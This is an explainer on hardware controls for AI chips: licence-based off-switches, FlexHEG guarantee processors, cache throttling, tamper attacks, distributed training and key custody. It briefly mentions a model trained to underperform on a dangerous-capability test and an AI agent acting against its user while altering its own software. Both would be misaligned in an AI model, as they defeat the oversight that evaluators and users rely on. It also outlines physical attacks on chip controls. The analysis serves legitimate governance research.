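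A dishonest company could exploit this. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a developer that claims to use 80 percent of its computing power for inference and 20 percent for training, while using its entire data centre for one training run. The total would be correct, so the regulator couldn't detect the lie from a counter alone. The regulator could also meter the traffic between chips, which is often heavier in training, but it would then be classifying workloads and would sometimes misclassify them.

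### Ten thousand small switches

If a chip checks its licence in only one place, an attacker has only one check to defeat. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, therefore proposes spreading thousands of small "security blocks" across the chip, each of which needs its own licence. Each block would go through the same cycle:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's allowance is zero.
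2. The block generates a random nonce, which the owner passes on to the authoriser.
3. If the authoriser approves, it signs a licence that is valid only for that nonce.
4. The block checks the signature and increases its allowance. Its copy of the public key is part of the circuit, so nobody can replace it with a software update.
5. The allowance falls by one with each operation that the block permits.
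6. At zero, the block stops doing its own small but essential job, such as adding numbers or directing data to the right part of the chip.

Petrie calls this a "deadman's switch", because the chip stops when it doesn't receive approval. An ordinary off-switch would need an outside signal to stop the chip, and nobody can reliably send one to a smuggled chip in an unknown building with no internet connection.

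The blocks would be tiny. Most of each one would be the circuit that checks signatures, which needs roughly 9,000 logic gates:

```
one block:       9,000 gates × 4 transistors   = 36,000, or under 40,000 in total
10,000 blocks:   10,000 × 40,000               = 400 million transistors
share of H100:   400 million ÷ 80 billion      = 0.5%
```

Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors may be too few once designers add protection against common attacks. Even if each block needed twice as many, the blocks would occupy only about 1 percent of the chip.

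Issuing the licences could be a bigger burden. In one calculation, Petrie assumes two licences per block per day. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 chips with 10,000 blocks each would need 200 million signatures a day, or about 2,300 per second. Computers can produce signatures that quickly, but the service would have to be very reliable. Petrie suggests letting licences last for days so a broken connection wouldn't immediately stop the chips. A power cut would be more disruptive because it would reset every allowance to zero, and the chips couldn't restart until new licences arrived.

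The off-switch can enforce any rule that the authoriser uses to decide who gets a licence, but Petrie's paper does not cover that decision. By itself, the hardware only shows that someone with the right key approved a certain amount of work. According to Ansari, as of April 2026 nobody had fabricated the design or tested it against physical attacks.

### Limits on links between chips

Another kind of rule would leave each chip at full speed but limit how many can work together. O'Gara and colleagues compare two ways to do this.

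With a "fixed set", the manufacturer groups chips so that they communicate quickly with one another but only slowly with anything outside the group. This is relatively simple, but chips in large clusters often fail, and the owner would need a secure way to replace them. With an "adjustable cap", each chip checks the cryptographic identity of every chip that tries to connect to it, and accepts only a certain number. A regulator could change that number with a signed message.

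Encryption could enforce either version. In the system Petrie and Aarne describe, the developer declares which chips need to communicate. A security processor attached to each chip then requests permission and receives the public keys of the approved partners. It creates a key for its outgoing data and sends that key only to those partners, so no other chip could read the data. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all the traffic on an H100's fastest links to other chips, up to 900 gigabytes per second, would take about 3 percent of the chip's computing power. Dedicated circuits could handle the encryption instead.

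This rule separates large training runs from small jobs better than a counter does, but new training methods are weakening it. The computers that trained the model INTELLECT-1 were in several countries and exchanged results only about once every 38 minutes, according to Ansari. The US proposal to limit outside links to less than one gigabyte per second would hardly slow such training. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 10 billion parameters takes up 20 gigabytes, which a link at that limit could send in 20 seconds, adding about 1 percent to each 38-minute cycle.

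The limit would still matter for the largest models. A trillion parameters take up 2,000 gigabytes and would take about 33 minutes to send over the same link, so training would take almost twice as long. Developers could reduce the delay by compressing the data or exchanging it less often. How long this kind of limit remains useful will depend largely on how much they can do this without producing a worse model.

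Ansari rates limits built into chips as "speculative", the lowest of four feasibility ratings, but considers external limits on cluster size possible in the near term. Neither would do much to prevent misuse of finished models, which can run on a few chips.

### A second processor to check the rules

The most ambitious design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. David Dalrymple developed the original concept. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) describes a "compliance processor" that could inspect instructions before the AI chip loads them. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) expanded the idea in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, a series of reports for ARIA, a British government research agency. They call the extra component a guarantee processor.

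A complete system would work roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer seals the AI chip, its memory and the guarantee processor inside one enclosure. If someone tries to open it, sensors trigger the deletion of its secret keys and, optionally, the destruction of the chip.
2. All data and instructions pass through the guarantee processor, or through a buffer that it can read.
3. The guarantee processor compares the chip's activity with a set of rules.
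4. If a job uses many chips, their guarantee processors exchange signed and encrypted records, so they can check the job as a whole.
5. The guarantee processor signs a certificate, for example that a model took less than 10^25 FLOP to train. It can also block a job that breaks a rule.
6. The owner has to install new firmware regularly, perhaps every three months, or the guarantee processor blocks the chip. An update can fix a security flaw or change the rules.

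The blocking in step 5 is optional, and some owners might want only the certificates. A developer could use them to prove something about its work without revealing the model or the data. Software could in theory do the same with zero-knowledge proofs, but IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* calls these "egregiously expensive" for AI.

### Counting what went into a model

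A guarantee processor could solve much of the problem with the two 10^26 FLOP jobs. It would keep a list of every chip, not just its own, whose work could have affected the data it holds, with a count of the work each has done. When it sends data to another chip, it sends the list too. The receiving processor adds any new chips to its own list, and if a chip is already there, it keeps the higher count.

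Petrie and Aarne use a small example to explain why one running total isn't enough. Chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends its result back. B reports a total of 3,000. If A added this to its own 2,000, it would get 5,000 and count its own work twice. If the chips instead keep a list with a separate entry for each chip, 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, the total is correctly 3,000. Such a list for a million chips would take only about 30 megabytes.

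In the training run, all 10,000 chips contribute to one model, so the total for that model reaches 10^26 FLOP. The chatbot could run on separate groups of, say, 32 chips that don't exchange data. Over the same 116 days, each group would do 32 × 10^22 = 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP, about 300 times less. A rule against training new models with more than 10^26 FLOP could therefore stop the training run without stopping the chatbot. The company would have to keep the groups separate, which is easier for a chatbot service than for a large training run.

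A developer could try to hide earlier work by saving a half-trained model and loading it later as if it were ordinary data. The guarantee processor could require an auditor's approval for large amounts of outside data, or proof that the data had existed for some time. Petrie and Aarne calculate that with a limit of 10^26 FLOP per job and a three-month wait, a developer would need ten restarts and at least 30 months to reach 10^27 FLOP. The limit would make a race to build a larger model much slower, though still possible.

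### Rules about more than quantity

To enforce other rules, a guarantee processor would need information about what the operations are for, at least in a technical sense. Petrie and Aarne prefer to have the developer's software declare each operation as the chip performs it. The guarantee processor would then repeat a random sample of the operations to check that the declarations are true. Ideally, it would be as fast as one of the 192 processing units in a Blackwell GPU, so it could check the work of one unit at a time.

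Software could then search the record for the steps that adjust a model's parameters, which would show that the chip was training a model. It might also recognise particular training methods or confirm that the developer had run certain tests. Rice's theorem is much less of an obstacle here because the software examines operations that have already happened rather than predicting what a program will do.

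Petrie and Aarne estimate that the simpler checks would take about four person-years to develop, and more sophisticated ones at least ten. One difficulty is the size of the record. At 10 kilobytes per second per chip, 100,000 chips would generate a gigabyte every second, so the processors would have to summarise the data as they went.

Petrie and colleagues describe several rules that go beyond the amount of computation:

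- A chip works only if it can confirm that it is near a trusted landmark.
- A model can leave the chip only in encrypted form, and only approved chips with the required safeguards can decrypt and run it.
- Training stops if the model scores too high on a test of dangerous abilities.
- A very large training run needs approval from several governments.

The rule about safeguards comes closest to controlling how people use a model. In the earlier example of the vaccine and toxin laboratories, attestation could prove that both had loaded a protein-design model with a filter, but either could have loaded a different program. Under this rule, the model wouldn't run without its filter. Somebody would still have to write a filter that recognises toxins, and the model's developer would have to keep unprotected copies from leaking.

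A developer could evade the rule about dangerous abilities by training a model to do badly on the test, and Petrie and colleagues call detecting this "a very difficult open problem". They are confident that some version of FlexHEG is feasible, but expect the first versions to compromise on security and on how sophisticated the rules can be. According to Ansari, they also consider the original vision of a chip that checks compliance fully automatically "unlikely to be feasible", partly because governments would see it as violating their sovereignty.

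### Slowing a chip instead of stopping it

Shutting down a chip also stops any harmless work it is doing. Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, look for a more gradual response. They are particularly concerned about an AI agent that acts against its user's wishes and can change the software on its own computer. Such an agent could not change controls built into the circuits.

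The method restricts the chip's fast memory. When a language model answers a question, it first reads the whole prompt and then writes the answer one token at a time. Reading reuses the same data many times, so it depends on enough space in the L2 cache, a fast memory that all of the chip's processing units share. Writing involves less arithmetic per piece of data, so the chip doesn't have enough other work to do during a delay.

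Ma and colleagues simulated both stages on a detailed software model of an A100:

| Restriction | Speed when reading a prompt | Speed when writing an answer |
|---|---|---|
| L2 cache reduced to one-eighth of its size | Down by up to 80% | Almost unchanged |
| L2 cache takes eight times as long to respond | Almost unchanged | Down by 80% |

A chip slowed by 80 percent takes five times as long to finish a job. An agent that needed one day to break into a network would need five, giving its owner more time to notice. The controls would take effect within 80,000 clock cycles, less than a tenth of a millisecond on an A100. They would also add little to a chip's cost, because they reuse familiar design techniques and add fewer than about 10,000 flip-flops, circuits that each store a single bit.

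These results come from a simulator, so chipmakers would still have to confirm them on real chips. The controls distinguish only between types of computation, so a hospital's language model would slow down as much as a criminal's if both received the same restriction. Ma and colleagues leave the decision about when to slow a chip to another system, such as a detector on the chip or a signed command from a trusted authority.

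### From paper to silicon

Ansari's survey is the most systematic attempt to judge how close such mechanisms are to use. It rates 20 of them as currently deployable, near-term, in need of research and development, or speculative. "In need of research and development" means that a mechanism is plausible but has no working prototype. The survey came out before the paper by Ma and colleagues, but it covers the other four designs:

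| Design | What it could limit | Ansari's rating, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Offline licensing | Amount or duration of work | Needs research and development |
| Embedded off-switches | The same, with thousands of separate checks | Needs research and development |
| Link limits built into chips | Number of chips working together | Speculative |
| FlexHEG | Compute behind a model, location, safeguards and possibly the type of training | Needs research and development |
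| Throttling of on-chip memory | Speed, after a command from elsewhere | Not rated |

Ansari then asks which mechanisms would suit different situations. A government regulating companies on its own territory can already use cloud companies' records and order those companies to close accounts. A treaty between rivals would need evidence and enforcement that neither side could fake, such as secure meters on chips, proof of training, FlexHEG and off-switches. Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms treaties need most are also the least mature.

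Physical inspections are one exception, because they suit a treaty well and Ansari rates them as currently deployable. The ratings are one researcher's judgement of published work, so they could miss progress inside chip companies or secret government projects. But the overall pattern is convincing, because a treaty has to work against governments that can take chips apart, while a domestic regulator mostly deals with companies that want to stay in business.

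CNAS estimated in January 2024 that leading firms could develop sufficiently secure versions of the mechanisms in 18 months to 4 years. Ansari cites the same study as estimating that it would take another 4 years for enough chips to have them. If chipmakers began a serious effort now, they would therefore need five and a half to eight years, finishing between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari suggests that advanced chipmaking may stop being concentrated in so few companies by about 2032 in a pessimistic scenario, or 2036 in an optimistic one. After that, governments could find it much harder to get the mechanisms into every advanced chip.

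Petrie and Aarne calculate a similar range differently. They allow one to four years to add guarantee processors to all the leading chip designs, then 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to become uncompetitive for the most advanced AI, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. They think it could take only two to four years if existing chips can be adapted easily, perhaps by replacing the network card that connects them to the rest of the data centre. They wanted the system ready for large-scale use by 2027, which now looks unachievable.

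Some components exist. Petrie and Aarne mention a FlexHEG prototype that measures a chip's power use in fine detail. A 2025 talk at BSides Las Vegas, a security conference, described a tested way to use off-the-shelf products to make a GPU destroy itself if someone tampers with it. Neither is close to a sealed guarantee processor that checks the work of thousands of chips.

Offline licensing could arrive sooner, because a basic version might need only new firmware. Manufacturers could then also add it to chips they have already sold, if the owners agreed to install it. Owners who planned to break the rules would have reason to refuse, so the firmware would work best on new chips or as a condition for exporting them.

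### What the licence provider would have to know

If these designs can be made secure, they could enforce most of the proxy rules proposed for AI chips. A licence can limit how much a chip computes and for how long. Encrypted links can limit the size of a cluster. A guarantee processor could add rules about location, approved programs and the compute used to train a model. That processor might also distinguish training from inference more reliably than a power meter, and could refuse to run programs that lack a proof of safety. All of these rules concern facts that a chip can measure or check.

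The software company and the criminal who search the same hospital code for security flaws would still pass all these tests. To treat them differently, the licence provider would need information that the chip can't supply: who they are, whether the hospitals' supplier has agreed to the search and what each customer plans to do with the results.

A regulator could ask for such information before it renewed a licence. Petrie and Aarne suggest making renewals depend on evidence that the owner has followed the rules. A cloud company might have to show that it had checked its customers' identities, investigated reports of misuse and closed the accounts of criminals. The hardware would give these demands more force than ordinary regulation, especially abroad, because a company that stopped cooperating would lose the use of its chips within days or weeks. But the regulator would keep renewing the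 licences of a company that broke the rules without leaving evidence.

A licence is also a crude way to punish misuse, because it applies to a chip rather than a customer. If 5,000 customers share a cluster and one of them is a fraudster, refusing a licence for the cluster would also stop the other 4,999. The cloud company could instead close the fraudster's account, without any special hardware.

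Timing makes this harder, because the criminal's search may finish within an hour, while the regulator may not hear about the break-in for weeks. Shorter licences would help only if somebody examined each job before it started, and a large cloud company may run millions of jobs a day. The reviewer would also have to see customers' work, which confidential computing is meant to prevent. Licences make much more sense for a training run that lasts 116 days, because people have time to ask what the model is for, and only a few companies have enough chips for one.

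## How could these controls fail?

A licence check or a guarantee processor would have to work for years inside a machine owned by the company it restricts, and that company might find a way to defeat it. Others could avoid it by using chips that never had it, or by learning to do the same job with so little compute that the limit no longer matters.

### When the owner is the attacker

A control on an AI chip has to resist the person who controls physical access to the chip, whereas most computer security keeps attackers away from the hardware. For example, a bank locks its server room, so a thief has to get in through the network.

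Physical possession gives a chip's owner several ways to attack its controls, and designers have to block all of them in advance because the owner needs only one to work. The owner controls the power supply, and a well-timed disturbance can make some chips skip a security check. A chip also has to use its secret key to sign anything, and small changes in its power draw as it signs can reveal information about the key. The owner can also buy ten identical chips and ruin nine while learning how to open the tenth.

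Chipmakers designed the security features of current AI chips to protect cloud customers who share hardware, not to control how the chips are used. In 2025, researchers showed that people with physical access can forge the signed reports, called attestations, that widely used secure processors produce. A regulator therefore can't rely on these reports alone if they come from a building that nobody inspects.

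How serious this is depends on the owner. A commercial firm might want to avoid licence fees or reporting duties. Ansari expects such firms to look mostly for software weaknesses, such as a flaw in the licence check, and thinks signed firmware and properly enforced secure boot can deal with most of these weaknesses.

A criminal group or other well-funded private actor in a country with weak enforcement could also attack the hardware. The tools for measuring a chip's power draw or disturbing its voltage are commercially available. Makers of bank cards and payment terminals have long defended against such attacks, but their defences require space, power and design effort, and Ansari thinks the plans for chip controls have largely ignored these requirements. The designs also have different weak points. Thousands of small off-switches would be exposed across the chip's surface. A single guarantee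 processor in a sealed box is easier to protect, but an attacker who gets through the seal defeats the whole control.

States have laboratories that can take a chip apart layer by layer and rewire individual circuits, but the work is slow. If a specialist needed a week to remove the control from one chip, the eight chips in a single server would take two months of labour, and 10,000 chips, enough for a very large training run, would take about 190 years. A software flaw is much worse for the regulator, because one person can find it and everyone else can copy the method, as PlayStation 3 owners did.

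A state that wants to free many chips from these controls would therefore do better to interfere before the chips leave the factory, where one hidden change could affect an entire production run. Petrie and Aarne point out that if a manufacturer adds the guarantee processor later, someone could divert chips before it goes on or separate the two afterwards. Building the processor into the same piece of silicon as the chip would make both harder, but that takes years longer and needs the chipmaker's help.

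### Seals and inspectors

Supporters of hardware controls reply that a control doesn't have to be unbreakable if it is tamper-evident, which means that interference leaves traces an inspector can find. Petrie and Aarne consider this enough to verify what an owner has done, as long as nobody could tamper with many chips unnoticed.

Random checks favour the inspector when the job is large, and that applies to broken seals as much as to undeclared training. Suppose an owner has 100,000 chips and an inspector examines 45 of them, chosen at random:

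| Chips with a broken seal | Chance that the inspector finds at least one |
|---|---|
| 10,000, for a very large training run | 99% |
| 8, for running a finished model on one server | 0.4% |

This assumes that the inspector recognises every broken seal and that the owner has declared every chip. Even so, a modest number of visits would make it very risky to tamper with as many chips as a frontier model requires, but inspections offer almost no protection against someone who needs only one server.

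Ansari compares this arrangement with the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. The agency keeps accounts of declared material, visits sites, installs cameras and seals, takes environmental samples and studies satellite images. It aims to detect the loss of enough material for a bomb (about 8 kilograms for plutonium) early enough for other countries to respond, but it can't physically stop a government from building one.

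Chips are harder to safeguard than uranium in one respect. An inspector can use a cotton swab to pick up particles left by handling uranium, sometimes years later. A forbidden calculation leaves no such residue, so the inspector has to rely on records that the chip or its owner kept.

The nuclear comparison also shows that seals can reveal a violation but can't stop it. In December 2002, North Korea removed the IAEA's seals and cameras from its nuclear site at Yongbyon and expelled the inspectors. Everyone knew at once, but North Korea still tested a nuclear weapon less than four years later.

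A seal would not stop an owner who doesn't mind being caught, so the enclosure would also need the self-destruct system that Petrie and Aarne describe. Smuggled chips would need it too, because no inspector visits them. But a chip that destroys itself is hard to maintain. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) report in *Agora* that when Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected failures interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours, mostly because of faults in the GPUs or their memory. Technicians have to repair or replace some of that hardware, and each chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, so even a small rate of false alarms would be expensive. Petrie and Aarne therefore include rare false positives and easy maintenance among their design goals.

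### Chips without the controls

Even a perfect control would restrict only the chips that contain it. The worldwide stock of AI chips is growing so fast that new chips soon provide more computing capacity than old ones. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports in November 2026 that the total computing capacity of AI chips had grown 2.6-fold in a year. If every chip made from today had a control and growth continued at that rate, today's chips would still supply 1 ÷ 2.6, or 38 percent, of all capacity after one year.

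Chinese factories would presumably not add American controls to their chips. Their output is hard to measure, but it seems small. One estimate is that China could import just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips it is expected to make in 2026, which implies that it will make fewer than 500,000. An H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as an H100. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom alone shipped Google processors equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, and NVIDIA leads the market. Chinese factories therefore probably supply at most about 5 percent of new capacity.

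| Share of world capacity without controls | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips sold before the controls began | 38% | 15% | 6% |
| New Chinese-made chips | 3% | 4% | 5% |
| Total | About 40% | About 20% | About 10% |

These rough figures would be lower if owners scrapped their old chips and higher if growth slowed. At 50 percent growth a year, for example, today's chips would still supply 44 percent of capacity after two years. The three years would begin only when the controlled chips went on sale, which is probably years away.

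Old chips without the controls would remain a risk even as their share fell, because they don't get slower. If each chip does 10^15 FLOP per second, the chips Broadcom shipped in that one quarter could together do 10^26 FLOP in 14 hours. An owner with 1 percent of them could do it in 58 days at top speed. The controls would become effective against large training runs only once the old chips had worn out, or once 10^26 FLOP no longer produced a model worth worrying about.

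The uncovered chips would also be unevenly spread. A Chinese company that buys only from Huawei would have no controlled chips, even if such chips made up 90 percent of the world's computing capacity. For now, that company would have much less capacity than its American rivals. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. Epoch AI expects Huawei to improve substantially by 2030, but thinks that export controls limit its most important ways to improve. Of the experts Ansari cites, one describes China's chipmaking as generations behind in key areas, while another sees some Chinese chips approaching parity with recent Western designs.

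The table leaves out consumer graphics cards, which are hard to count and exempt under most proposals. They matter more for running models than for training them. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models able to run on a consumer GPU lagged the most advanced models by a year or less on several measures. If that lag holds, by next year an uncontrolled gaming computer will be able to do much of what a controlled data centre can do today.

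### Training over the internet

Training on consumer cards is also possible, though still on a small scale. Avraham and colleagues at Pluralis Research trained the model Pluralis-8B over 40 days on computers belonging to 330 contributors. Most contributors used consumer GPUs over ordinary internet connections, and they joined and left as they liked. None of them held the whole model. For the same computing power, the system did 63 percent as much training as a conventional cluster of H100s.

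Pluralis's run took about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP. Doing 10^26 FLOP in the same time and in the same way would have required about 1.3 million contributors.

Data-centre chips in different places can do much more. In March 2026, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, described what was then the largest training run of this kind, and it seems to hold the record still. Anyone with at least eight NVIDIA B200s could join. The table compares it with other recent runs, using the rule of thumb of 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

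| Model | Hardware | Parameters | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B | Mostly consumer GPUs, over the internet | 8.6 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP |
| INTELLECT-1 | Up to 112 H100s, over the internet | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Covenant-72B | Groups of eight or more B200s, over the internet | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Marin 535B | 792 GPUs in 11 racks | 535 billion, 23 billion in use at a time | 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP |

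Covenant-72B is bad news for limits on the links between chips. Each participant trained alone for 30 steps and then shared the results, but sent only the largest 64 of every 4,096 changes to the model. Each change took 2 bits, plus 12 bits to record which parameter it belonged to:

```
changes to send:     72 billion ÷ 64              = 1.125 billion
size of the message: 1.125 billion × 14 bits      = about 2 gigabytes
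without compression: 72 billion × 32 bits         = 288 gigabytes
```

The US proposal to limit outside links to less than one gigabyte per second would have lengthened that upload to a little over two seconds. With 20 participants, each would also have had to download about 40 gigabytes, which would have taken about 40 seconds. The 30 training steps between exchanges would take eight B200s nearly five minutes even at top speed. Nobody seems to have shown that the same compression works for a model with a trillion parameters. If it did, sending an update over such a link would take about 27 seconds, compared with about 67 minutes for an uncompressed update at 32 bits per parameter.

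A cap on the number of chips in a group would not have stopped the run either, since a group could be as small as one server.

On the other hand, the finished model was far from the state of the art. It scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, compared with 65.6 percent for LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023. Its training used about one-twentieth of the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Training over the internet also appears hard to get right. An earlier internet run, Consilience, produced a 40-billion-parameter checkpoint that scored 24.2 percent on the same exam, no better than guessing.

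Large companies have faster connections. NVIDIA trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres about 1,000 km apart, with roughly 1,500 GPUs in each, and kept over 96 percent of its single-site speed. Google DeepMind (2026) has since described a way to divide a training run among distant groups of chips, so that a failure in one barely affects the others. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* concludes that a company could spread a 10-gigawatt training run over 23 sites, connected by 4,800 km of optical fibre.

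Because developers can train one model across many sites, a limit on the size of a single data centre would not limit the size of a model. But 23 power-hungry sites and a fibre network across half a continent would be hard to hide. At present, developers can train across distant sites either cheaply with anonymous partners or at the scale of the most advanced models, but not both. Ansari thinks that if distributed training keeps improving, governments could within a decade lose their ability to detect frontier training.

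Even a single modest cluster can now train a large model. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced an open scientific project that used donated computing time and let anyone follow its progress live. Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) reports that the run was planned to use 11 racks of 72 GPUs each for about three months. The same 792 GPUs would pass 10^25 FLOP if they ran for 11 months. A cap low enough to prevent that would also have made it much harder for Marin's academics to do their work in public.

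Distributed training mainly defeats rules about how many chips are in one place or how fast they can communicate. Each B200 in the Covenant run could still have had a meter or needed a licence, wherever it was, and a guarantee processor could have added up the work of all of them.

### When less compute is enough

A fixed limit on compute gets weaker as developers learn to do more with the same amount. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for 0.04 cents a question.

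Suppose the compute needed to train a model of a given ability fell just as fast:

```
fall over two years:                      13 × 13       = 169-fold
a model that takes 10^25 FLOP today
would then take:                          10^25 ÷ 169   = about 6 × 10^22 FLOP
```

Within two years, a regulator who wanted to keep catching the same kind of model would have to lower the threshold from 10^25 FLOP to the size of the INTELLECT-1 run, which used at most 112 H100s. If the threshold stayed at 10^25 FLOP, it would by then let through models that take 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP to train today.

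The supposition is probably too pessimistic, because Roodman and Bye measured the cost of running a model, not the compute used to train it. A developer can often make a model cheaper to run by spending more on its training, for example by training a small model for much longer. Prices also depend on competition. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies briefly charge extra for a new level of performance until rivals catch up, and some companies may be selling at a loss.

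Hardware has improved as well. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its capacity for arithmetic grew 2.6-fold, partly because newer chips have better memory and faster links. The same number of operations can therefore produce a greater number of useful answers. *The Price of Progress* (2025) attributes falling prices to economic forces, better hardware and better algorithms. Of these, only better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed.

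The rate is also disputed. Roodman and Bye found that the fall slows to 4.7-fold a year once a level of performance is two years old. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built a price index that adjusts for the quality of each model and found that prices roughly halved each year. The price per completed task, however, had stopped falling, because newer models use many more tokens to reason about each task. Zhu also found that leaving out tests that models may have seen during training barely changed the ranking of the models but changed the estimated price trend considerably.

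The next table applies each rate to training compute:

| If required compute fell each year by a factor of | Compute needed after two years for a model that takes 10^25 FLOP today | A recent run of about that size |
|---|---|---|
| 13 (Roodman and Bye, average) | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | INTELLECT-1 |
| 4.7 (Roodman and Bye, older levels of performance) | 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP | Covenant-72B |
| 2.1 (Zhu, adjusted for quality) | 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP | Marin 535B |

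Even at the slowest of these rates, a cluster like Marin's could train the model two years from now, and at the middle rate, strangers could train it together over the internet.

One response is to keep lowering the threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing so whenever a model reaches a given score on a broad set of tests with less compute than the previous best. This would work better than a fixed threshold, but regulators would learn of an improvement only after a developer had made it, and only if the developer reported it. Each reduction would also subject more harmless work to the controls. Ansari cites a warning that limits low enough to stop attacks using miniature AI systems would disrupt many academic and business projects.

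Another response is that the most capable systems will still need the most compute. A better algorithm also improves what a large cluster can do, so the owner of the large cluster stays ahead. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* calls compute scaling "the key to AI progress", and the leading companies spend as if they agree. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, even though any given level of performance keeps getting cheaper. Some of that money pays for serving customers, but companies would be unlikely to increase their spending so quickly if they no longer needed large clusters to compete.

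This reply is convincing for a regulator who cares about who has the best model. A limit on compute could keep a rival behind, or give governments time to study each new generation before everyone can build it. The length of the delay depends on how fast algorithms improve. Suppose a limit holds one developer to a hundredth of the compute that the leaders use. That developer can match today's leading models in 1.8 years if the compute needed to build them falls 13-fold a year, or in 4.2 years if it falls threefold a year.

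The reply is much weaker for harms that depend on what a model can do rather than on whether a better one exists. A model that can find security flaws in hospital software will still be able to find them in two years. Defenders may have a stronger model by then and may have fixed many of the flaws, but hospitals that are slow to update would remain exposed.

### What better engineering could fix

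Tampering is the failure that engineers have the best chance of preventing. They can give every chip its own key, so that stealing one key doesn't compromise the others, and add defences against voltage attacks. They can also publish designs for outsiders to test and build enclosures that survive ordinary repairs. These measures only need to make removing the controls from 10,000 chips slower and more expensive than complying with them. Engineers have already done something similar for bank cards, though against attackers with far less money than a government.

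Developers can get around limits on cluster size by spreading training across several sites. Metering the work of each chip, instead of counting the chips in a building, could partly fix this. New firmware or add-on processors could cover some of the older chips, if inspectors or export conditions pushed owners to install them. Changes to NVIDIA's designs would not add controls to the chips that Huawei makes.

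These controls could fail without any engineering fault, because better algorithms reduce the compute that AI needs. Regulators can update a limit on compute, but they can't stop people from discovering such algorithms, and a more secure meter would only enforce an outdated limit more reliably. Controls on training also can't affect a finished model that anyone can already download.

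## Who would hold the keys, and what would the controls cost?

If engineers made these controls secure and every new AI chip needed a signed licence to run, whoever held the signing key could decide who could use those chips. A hospital whose licence was about to run out would have to persuade the key holder to renew it. If the key holder could also sign new firmware, it could change the rules after the hospital had bought its chips.

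The manufacturer is the easiest choice to hold the keys, because NVIDIA already signs its chips' firmware and understands them better than any regulator. NVIDIA also influences who gets computing power. In November 2026, it reportedly told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, 2026).

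The case for having a government hold the keys is that chip companies profit from sales they ought to refuse. At the Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December, chairman Tim Scott asked whether companies could hold America's most sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, partly agreed. He told the senators that the government sets policy, that NVIDIA must comply, and that no company can stop smuggling alone (Huang, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026).

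The chip's owner also has a claim to the keys, having paid for the chip and having the most to lose if it stops, but most of these controls are meant to restrain owners. A group of countries might be the only key holder that rivals would accept, since neither the United States nor China would let the other switch off its data centres.

### China's summons and NVIDIA's reply

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over "backdoor security risks" in the H20. The US government had let the company resume sales of the chip to China about two weeks earlier, according to CTV News. TRT World reports that the regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips, and said American AI experts had revealed that NVIDIA's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. The regulator told NVIDIA to explain the risks and submit documents.

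NVIDIA denied that its chips had any backdoor. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* points out that Chinese law doesn't normally treat a summons as a penalty.

Neither reason shows that the H20 had a hidden switch. Lawmakers would have little need to demand tracking if the chips already had it, and a company can know how to build a switch without building one. But Chinese officials couldn't easily confirm NVIDIA's denial, because most of the firmware is secret.

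NVIDIA set out its position more fully that August in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. A kill switch lets someone else disable a chip, and a backdoor is a hidden way into it. NVIDIA argued that either would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", because attackers could use access built for the authorities. It also argued that good security uses several layers, so that one flaw isn't enough to bring down a system, whereas a built-in switch creates a single point of failure. It compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake, and cited the Clipper chip as a warning.

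This argument is persuasive, but the damage a thief could do depends on which key they stole. Someone who copied the key that signs licences could let smuggled chips run, but they would have to block the genuine licences to stop other people's chips. The key that signs firmware is more dangerous, because a thief could use it to sign a program that disables a chip. NVIDIA already has to protect such a key. For now, an owner can decline an update that looks suspicious, but a rule that made updates compulsory would remove that protection.

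NVIDIA also wrote that no secret backdoor can be good. That objection doesn't apply to a licence system with a public design, though such a system could still be a single point of failure.

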